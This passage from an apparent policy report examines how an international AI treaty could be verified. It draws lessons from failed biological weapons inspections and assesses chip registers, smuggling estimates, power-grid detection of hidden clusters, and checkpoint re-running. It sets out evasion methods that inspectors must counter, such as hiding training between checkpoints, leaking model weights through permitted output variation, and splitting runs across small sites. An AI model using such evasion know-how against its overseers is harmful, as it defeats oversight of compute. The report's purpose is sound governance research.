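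Its best practical evidence came from two trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held another at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 treaty members set up a new group to negotiate a binding agreement. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its mandate, which called for reliable, cheap and unintrusive measures covering all relevant facilities. Those aims conflict, since a cheap and unintrusive system can't examine much. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, who had also led VEREX, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, countries would declare certain facilities, accept visits to some of them, and face investigations if other countries suspected a violation.

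On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol's text and ruled out supporting an amended version. The US government's International Information Programs (2001) published his statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*. His main argument was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep a complete list. He said countries would therefore declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that.

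Suppose countries declared one relevant site in ten, and inspectors visited one declared site in ten each year. The average relevant site would then have a 1% chance of a visit each year. A country that wanted to cheat could avoid routine visits entirely by working at an undeclared site. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

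He contrasted this with chemical weapons, whose ingredients are toxic and corrosive and, for economic reasons, are made in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. He exaggerated when he said that inspectors regularly visit every such plant. They too visit only a sample, but they choose it from a much more complete list.

Mahley also feared for trade secrets and for America's biodefence programme, the largest that any country in the talks had described. He argued that even a plant's total capacity could reveal a company's market and profits, and that a firm that covered up its equipment might attract false accusations. American drug companies had similar worries, and their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits and preferred inspections prompted by evidence of a violation.

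In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision a huge mistake. They noted that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the negotiations had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for agreement, and that several American objections concerned dangers the text did not contain. They also pointed out that the United States had submitted only about 3.5% of the working papers, which suggests a lack of effort but does not affect whether its objections were right.

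The better argument from Mahley's critics was that the protocol didn't have to catch cheats on its own. Combined with export controls, protective medicine and the threat of retaliation, it might persuade a government that biological weapons weren't worth the trouble. Mahley judged the protocol by whether inspectors would find a secret programme, but it could fail that test and still make such a programme harder to run, which was his critics' standard.

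The talks stopped after the United States rejected the protocol, but American support might not have saved it. Some delegations wanted the protocol to end separate export controls between members, which the United States would never have accepted.

Members tried again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the biological treaty, but the treaty still has no inspectorate. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, keeps the topic but adds that the group's creation doesn't affect the 1994 negotiating mandate, which has never formally ended. A week earlier, President Trump had told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

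### Which explanation fits the evidence

Commercial secrecy is the weakest explanation for the difference. Chemical companies also had valuable secrets, and trial inspections in both industries suggested that companies could protect them. Only two of the trials were at biological plants, but their results count against the American objection that inspections would expose trade secrets.

Industry support mattered more. An article on openDemocracy credits the chemical industry with making the rules on dual-use chemicals possible, because companies saw a long-term benefit in proving that they weren't making weapons. Firms joined the talks in 1986, according to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's treaty authority. But cooperation was easier for chemical firms, because negotiators could exempt thousands of small ones by setting a threshold in tonnes. Such a threshold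 wouldn't make sense for microbes, which multiply, so a biological treaty would have had to burden far more companies while providing less assurance.

Trial inspections helped the chemical negotiators a great deal, but most took place after the Soviet Union had accepted inspection in 1987. The trials made an agreement workable once governments wanted one. More trials at vaccine plants might have reassured drug companies that their secrets were safe, but they wouldn't have shortened Mahley's list of facilities.

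The evidence best supports the physical explanation, that chemical weapons require larger quantities and more distinctive factories than biological weapons do. The chemical treaty's inspectors did well with stockpiles of thousands of tonnes but badly with the small quantities that are enough for an assassination. Biological weapons are also dangerous in small quantities. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing a few grams of anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the spores came from an army laboratory that held anthrax legally. AI presents both kinds of problem, because training a frontier model is as conspicuous as making nerve gas by the tonne, but running a stolen model is less conspicuous.

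The physical difficulty of detecting biological weapons is only part of the reason they are not inspected, because more than 50 governments were willing to accept an inspection system that would have missed a lot. The order of negotiations also made biological inspections harder to secure. The chemical treaty included both the ban and inspections, so a government that wanted its rivals to disarm had to let inspectors in. Countries had already promised to give up biological weapons before serious negotiations over inspections began, so those that disliked inspectors could refuse them without losing the ban.

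## Finding and counting AI chips

Biological inspections failed partly because nobody could list all the relevant laboratories. AI chips should be easier to list, since almost all of them come from a few factories and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. But as far as Scher and Thiergart could tell in 2024, nobody had centrally tracked the millions already in use, and some have since been found in places where they weren't supposed to be.

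### From the factory to the data centre

A chip passes through several companies before anyone switches it on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, show how few companies control the early steps. A register could record something at each one:

| Step | Who dominates it | What a register could record |
|---|---|---|
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Where each machine is |
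| Making the processor | TSMC makes almost all advanced ones | Silicon wafers used, working chips and scrap |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Units shipped, and to whom |
| Packaging processor and memory together | TSMC | Serial number of each finished chip |
| Building servers | Several firms, including Supermicro and Dell | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
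| Installing them in a data centre | Mostly the largest cloud and internet companies | Owner, address, resale and breakdowns |

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. Some chips on every wafer fail, so inspectors would have to audit the scrap as well as the output. They could also check memory shipments. If the three memory makers ship much more than the declared chips could use, somebody may be making undeclared ones. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the memory makers are South Korean, so the United States and China couldn't count new chips at the source without other countries' help.

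Chips are harder to track once they leave the packaging plant. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, relies mainly on chip vendors' revenue. Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, and the final owner may not have the chips running until months later. A register could track chips during this period if every company had to document each transfer.

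Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be enough to keep new chips inside a regime, because in the worst case governments could shut the few factories that make them. Their argument holds on technical grounds, but a shutdown would be enormously expensive, and their analysis leaves out commercial and legal obstacles.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run between several sites.

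### Chips that have already gone astray

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed provides some evidence of how chips are diverted when nobody keeps a register of them. Analysts measure stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

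Public allegations of diverted or missing chips, most of them still unproven in April 2026, add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. If these figures are right, a physical count revealed a gap that sales records alone would not have shown.

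Epoch AI estimated total diversion from the known cases by assuming that reporters and prosecutors had noticed about a quarter of it. It based that rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. A second calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar total, but both estimates have such wide ranges that they were almost certain to overlap. Epoch AI adapted the second calculation from a model by CNAS, a Washington think tank, which had estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 (CNAS, 2025).

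Customs records can also reveal smuggling, but slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, when some of those servers could have been running for more than two years.

The amount of smuggling so far may overstate how many chips a treaty would lose track of. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. If China had signed an agreement, its police would have a reason to look for the chips. But a government that wanted to cheat would be much harder to catch than a smuggler.

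Chips that China makes for itself never cross a border, so export records don't cover them. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 Huawei had a large data centre running on Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, though Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its capacity at 7% of the largest American site's. Counting these chips would require inspectors inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now, because such plants are too big and complex.

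The older stock of chips is the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of them to a building, partly because it looked only for large sites. They expect researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Public figures can't make that estimate much more precise. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated its total by around a million H100-equivalents.

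### What a hidden cluster could compute

A million missing chips would be a serious problem if they worked together and a minor one if thousands of buyers had a few each. The basic formula is:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time

An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a developer uses 40% of that, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips does about 4 × 10^18 per second and would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days.

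| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The columns cover the range of hard limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Inspectors could ignore a thousand missing chips if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but not if it were 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips could exceed in a month. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips four years or 100,000 chips about five months.

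These times could easily be off by a factor of two, because the same chip works about twice as fast at lower precision. Chip failures, which are not counted here, would make them longer, and better algorithms would make them shorter by reducing the compute a cheat needs.

The table also shows that larger clusters give inspectors less warning time. A cluster of 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10,000, but inspectors would have only a month to find it before it performed 10^26 FLOP.

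### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can search a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. A hall for that many chips covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

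The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin: one researcher's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Even sites that nobody is trying to hide can be hard to find or measure. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI found some data centres that no news story, rumour or database had mentioned. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling fans, but the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Epoch AI told 404 Media that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

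Power companies can detect much smaller sites than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines clusters as small as 16 H100s. With cooling, a cluster that size draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load as flat as an AI cluster's. Parshall concludes that a small cluster with its own meter would almost always stand out.

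Utilities have detected hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The provincial utility compared the power it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a business that uses much more power. Parshall doesn't expect electricity data to reveal such clusters, and instead calculates how many sites inspectors would have to visit. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips. A cheat who split a run of 10^26 FLOP into 16-chip clusters would need 131 of them. Inspectors who visited about 5,300 random sites over two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

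| Size of secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance | Inspections a year if the cheat picks the hardest sites to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are manageable. A larger run is easier to catch because it needs more sites. The figures assume that a visit always finds any cluster present.

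They also assume that finding a site within two years is soon enough. If inspectors spread their visits evenly, they would have only about a 53% chance of finding it in the first six months. Parshall chose two years because a developer has no reason to start a training run so long that a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. That limit is two years if a treaty has already slowed progress a great deal. At today's pace, the limit is about four and a half months, so a cheat would need more chips at once and inspectors would have much less time to find the site.

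The most important assumption is that inspectors can trust the power data. That is reasonable if the US government is looking for a rogue company in the United States. But if the US and Chinese governments are checking on each other, the government being checked controls the grid and can edit the records. Parshall limits the conclusion to the domestic case and does not consider sites that generate their own power. The work is therefore good evidence that a government could police its own companies as promised, but weak evidence that a rival government could verify that it had.

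Purchases also leave traces. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking suppliers for their records. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares spreading out purchases to avoid detection with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, a practice money-laundering investigators already know how to spot. Inspectors who found one small site could also use it to learn about the rest of the network. But Rahman doesn't think any single method would defeat a determined state.

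People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Electricians, technicians and internet providers would all have some chance of noticing a strange installation, and a cheat who used more sites would need more of these people. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programmes, but can't say how much these would help. They conclude that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

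### What is ready now

In their study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to develop each tool for locating chips:

| Tool | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under a year | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Inspectors who count chips and check serial numbers | Under a year | Governments must let them in |
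| Satellite searches | Under a year | Images rarely show whether a data centre is used for AI |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under two years | It requires a permanent foreign presence |
| Seals or enclosures that show tampering | One to five years | They reveal tampering but don't stop it |
| Chips that work out their location from the delay in replies from distant servers | Two to four years | An owner might extract the chip's secret key |

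Scher and Thiergart rated all six tools "high" for feasibility, so the lead times are more informative than the ratings. The estimates date from November 2024, but MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study is broadly consistent with them.

New chips with built-in location checks would also take more than a year to make up most of the world's compute. A faster option is to enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the box and another year to produce and install it. Installing it would require physical access to every chip, so a country that wanted to avoid foreign inspectors would first have to admit foreign technicians, or at least convince its rival that its own technicians had installed the boxes honestly.

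Scher and Thiergart were most doubtful about searching for secret data centres. They thought it was unlikely to be the "load-bearing" part of a regime, though it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Parshall's results suggest that this is too pessimistic where inspectors can trust the power data. But Scher and Thiergart were considering a dishonest government, and their doubts still seem right in that case.

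### Are there too many chips to count?

One objection to international control is that AI chips are too numerous and too widely owned to track. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google.

Inspectors wouldn't have to count them all. Suppose a declared site lists 100,000 chips, but 1,000 are missing. Inspectors pick entries from the register at random and check whether the chip with that serial number is there. The rule that nuclear inspectors use for a store of plutonium gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

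100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the total. If 1% of the chips in a register of 20 million were missing, 300 checks would be enough. But if only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 60,000 checks, so small losses are hard to find. To tell whether a chip was diverted or broke down, inspectors would need to see a record of every failed chip and examine the chip itself.

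Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with a few companies in two countries.

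The objection is stronger for the 29% that the five companies don't own, which comes to almost six million H100-equivalents, enough for 58 clusters of 100,000. Some of it belongs to other well-known companies, but it also includes the untraced chips.

If governments started registering chips at the factory, the register would cover most of the world's compute fairly soon. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued for two years, the chips in use today would make up only about 16% of total computing power. But those chips would still exist, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 of them would be just as dangerous after the total had grown sixfold.

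## Checking what declared AI chips are used for

Inspectors can learn from a register that a site holds 100,000 AI chips, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, they need some information about the computations themselves, which is the information owners most want to keep private.

An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model. Training data and algorithms are trade secrets too, and some chips may be used by an army or an intelligence agency. In chemical weapons inspections, managed access lets hosts hide secrets that are irrelevant to the inspection. It doesn't help much when inspectors have to check the secret itself.

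The owner also controls the machines that produce the evidence. A dishonest owner could edit logs, falsify readings or hand over a harmless model for testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the inspectors' job into four claims they have to confirm:

- The owner really did the work it reported.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- No large undeclared cluster exists.

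The search for hidden sites covers the last claim. A cheater needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so the regime is about as strong as the weakest one.

### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a declared site has 100,000 H100 chips, enough to reach the limit in about 29 days. The owner reports training a model with 100 billion weights on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this run would have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is legal. Inspectors could check the report in five steps:

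1. The owner commits to a record. Its software saves the settings, the random seed, the order of the training data and, at regular intervals, a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that moment. The owner keeps these files and gives inspectors only a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
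2. Devices on the network cables, known as taps, hash the data that passes between the machines or in and out of the building. This gives inspectors evidence that doesn't come from the owner's own logs.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random, after the owner has committed to all of it.
4. A computer that both sides trust receives the original files for those parts and confirms that they match the hashes. It then loads one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next.
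5. The computer compares its result with the owner's checkpoint and reports only whether they match.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking training runs from saved checkpoints, and noted that repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original training. Repeating a sample takes much less. The reported run would take about 17 days. Suppose its owner saves 10,000 checkpoints, about one every two and a half minutes. If 1% of the segments between checkpoints are false, repeating 300 segments gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. That is 3% of the original work, which would take 3,000 trusted chips about 17 days. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut the repeated work to 0.3%, but at roughly a terabyte each, they would fill 100,000 terabytes.

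A cleverer cheat would hide a month of training between two checkpoints and claim that it took two and a half minutes. Only one segment in 10,000 would be false, so 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors could look for this by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, since a month of training should change the weights far more than two and a half minutes would. They would also have to check where the starting weights came from, or the owner could keep training one model and declare each month's work as a new run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an owner might fake results it never computed, and that detecting this takes further tests.

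### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors can't rule out other uses of the chips just by repeating a reported job. To do that, they need compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a registry of what the chips did, checks that the registry is correct, and a demonstration that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

In a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 useful operations, so a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take 8% of their time. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' work, the other 5% is too little for a violation. If they can account for only 90%, it isn't. The precision they need depends on the limit and the size of the site:

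| Limit on training | Share of a year's work at 10,000 chips | At 100,000 chips | At 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 79% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |

The inspectors' margin of error has to be smaller than the figure in the table, so larger sites are harder to audit, even though they are easier to find.

Power meters and other sensors could help detect unreported work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for reported jobs that ran slower than they should have, or chips that drew more power than those jobs needed. But an owner could deliberately report inefficient software and run something else in the time supposedly lost. It could also pad the record by repeating operations needlessly. Scher and Thiergart concede that, for most methods, proving too few hours remain for unreported work is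 not trivial.

Inspectors could also require the owner to erase the machines' memory from time to time and prove it, which would make it harder to keep a hidden model there. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, estimates that this takes about 24 hours for an Nvidia GB200 system, mostly because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes for each tray of chips. A full wipe every month would take up about 3% of the owner's computing time, which a government might accept if the treaty mattered enough to it.

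### Why two honest runs can differ

Re-running is not simple, because the same calculation can give different answers. Computers round their results, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

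AI chips split long sums among many small processing units. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A different order can change the result slightly. Even a tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on one model, produced 80 different answers.

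*SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights. Inspectors would therefore repeat short segments of a run, since a few steps from a known checkpoint with known data are reproducible apart from rounding differences.

If inspectors re-run a model to check its outputs and accept near-matches, a cheating owner can hide information in the permitted variation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each output token, even when inspectors use the same random seed. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy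 and the owner controls all the outputs.

### How well re-running works so far

Researchers have tried both approximate and exact comparisons, mostly on inference. Karvonen and colleagues tested the approximate approach on three models with up to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so they had the owner and the inspector use the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens then matched.

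One method could almost perfectly distinguish honest output from that of a model secretly compressed to four bits per weight, after about 300 tokens. This matters for compute accounting because an owner could report running the full model, run the compressed copy and use the spare capacity for something else. The researchers scored the tests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method requires no extra computing from the owner, and the inspector can check an answer faster than the owner can generate it. A second version, which compares small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, could detect the compressed model from as few as two tokens, but the owner has to save a few extra bytes per token.

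The approximate method works less well when the two sides use different hardware. With the largest model and honest runs on a mix of chip types, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words, though other ways of combining the scores did better. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports a more worrying failure, in which the method flagged legitimate compressed models as malicious. The method wasn't designed for that task, but false accusations between rival governments could wreck a treaty.

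Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors can often demand that a repeated run match the original exactly. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software and settings stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. An owner would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the work between chips, the software versions, and how many requests each chip handled at once.

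Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With such exact reproduction, inspectors can use rounding errors to tell which hardware and software the owner actually used.

If 0.1% of an owner's records are false, re-running 3,200 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya calculates that this would take about three server processors running all day, or 275 for a larger sample of much longer texts. Imitating the chips' rounding would probably multiply both figures by at least ten. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that imitating AI chips would multiply the computation needed by around 10,000.

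The evidence is weaker for training than for inference, even though a cap on training compute is one of the simplest rules a treaty could set. Cankaya tested only inference. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes getting identical training results on three types of chip by having one party log its rounding decisions and the other copy them. The largest model in the experiment had 117 million weights, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

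Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, may eventually offer a neater solution. They let an owner prove that it did a calculation without revealing the inputs. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### Built into the chip or attached to it

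Evidence of what a chip is used for can come from the chip itself or from a separate device that monitors it. Two existing security features would help chips provide this evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing protects data while the chip is using it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets.

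| | Features inside AI chips | Separate taps and sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust required | Inspectors must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Both sides must vet the devices, which can be simple and open to examination |
| Readiness | Versions exist, but probably not secure enough to stop a hostile state | Basic sensors can fit existing sites; taps on every link between chips would need redesigned hardware |
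| Cost | Possibly the replacement of millions of insecure chips | Possibly millions of devices, plus a trusted computer to analyse the data |
| Precision | Direct view of code and data | Indirect, with a margin of error |

Built-in features have a poor security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

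Trust is an even bigger problem between the United States and China. Chinese inspectors would have to trust that Nvidia had built no secret loopholes into its chips, and American inspectors would have to trust the same of Huawei. Separate devices look like the better starting point, because both governments can take samples apart and neither has to replace its chips first.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed one such device, a gateway for all the traffic in and out of a data centre. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signal so that it can check the other's equipment. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. The gateway hashes the contents of each message, overwrites unused fields where someone could hide information, and evens out the timing. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months, but had not built one when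 they published the design.

The gateway would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training the model or using it inside. A hidden model that did AI research on site might need to send out only short answers. The designers acknowledge this gap and suggest adding taps between the machines.

### A computer that both sides trust

Re-running also requires a data centre that both parties trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because the owner has to send its most valuable files there and the inspectors have to believe the results.

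*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes dividing control of the building between inspectors and the owner. Inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the owner would control the space around them, block radio signals and search people as they leave. Little more than a verdict could leave the building, even though large amounts of data could enter.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side bring computers it trusts. Both sets of computers would repeat the same work, and the parties would compare the results under controlled conditions. Neither government would need to trust the other's chips, but both would still have to trust the room where the checking is done. Securing a room is a more familiar problem, since governments already know how to guard buildings and search visitors.

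### The two main studies

Two studies from July 2025 assess whether these pieces could add up to a system that rival states would rely on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from researchers mainly at the think tank RAND, looks for methods that would work against a state determined to hide a violation. It covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, and draws on 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of verification:

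1. Security features inside the chips.
2. Network taps.
3. Power meters and other sensors.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence work.

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. The three that rely on people could start soonest, since big projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, closely watched team, and automation reduces the number of people involved. The study found plausible answers to every technical problem it identified, but concluded that cheaters could probably get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress, for which its main findings give no date.

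The other study is by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, from a group led by Oxford University. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
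- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would fit data centres with purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run the confidential checks. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

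The studies disagree about whether checks should cover small-scale computing. The RAND-led team leaves small jobs out, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users, while the Oxford-led team of Harack and colleagues expects inspectors to need access to small data centres too. The teams also disagree about how much spying can reveal. The RAND-led team counts intelligence work as a full layer in its six-layer approach, but the Oxford-led team thinks one state can learn little about another's computing without its cooperation. The Oxford-led team seems more convincing on routine checks, because a satellite can't see what a chip is calculating, though intelligence agencies might still recruit someone who can.

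Their agreement that verification is achievable in principle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher Miles Brundage worked on both. Scher co-wrote both the warning about the trusted data centre and the Oxford study. The warning and the study are compatible if the data centre is difficult to build today but possible with years of work.

The five-year estimate matters because algorithms keep improving. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, five years would cut it by a factor of 243. To block the same capability, a treaty would have to lower its limit from 10^26 FLOP to about 4 × 10^23. That much compute is 0.03% of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100s. Power meters are unlikely ever to be that precise, so inspectors would have to rely on exact re-running of workloads, or governments would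 have to slow algorithmic research as well.

### What people have built

The simplest prototype limits how fast servers can exchange data. When many chips train a model together, they constantly share corrections to its weights, while separate copies of a finished model can answer users without exchanging data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. In one comparison, training sent about one gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about ten kilobytes a second.

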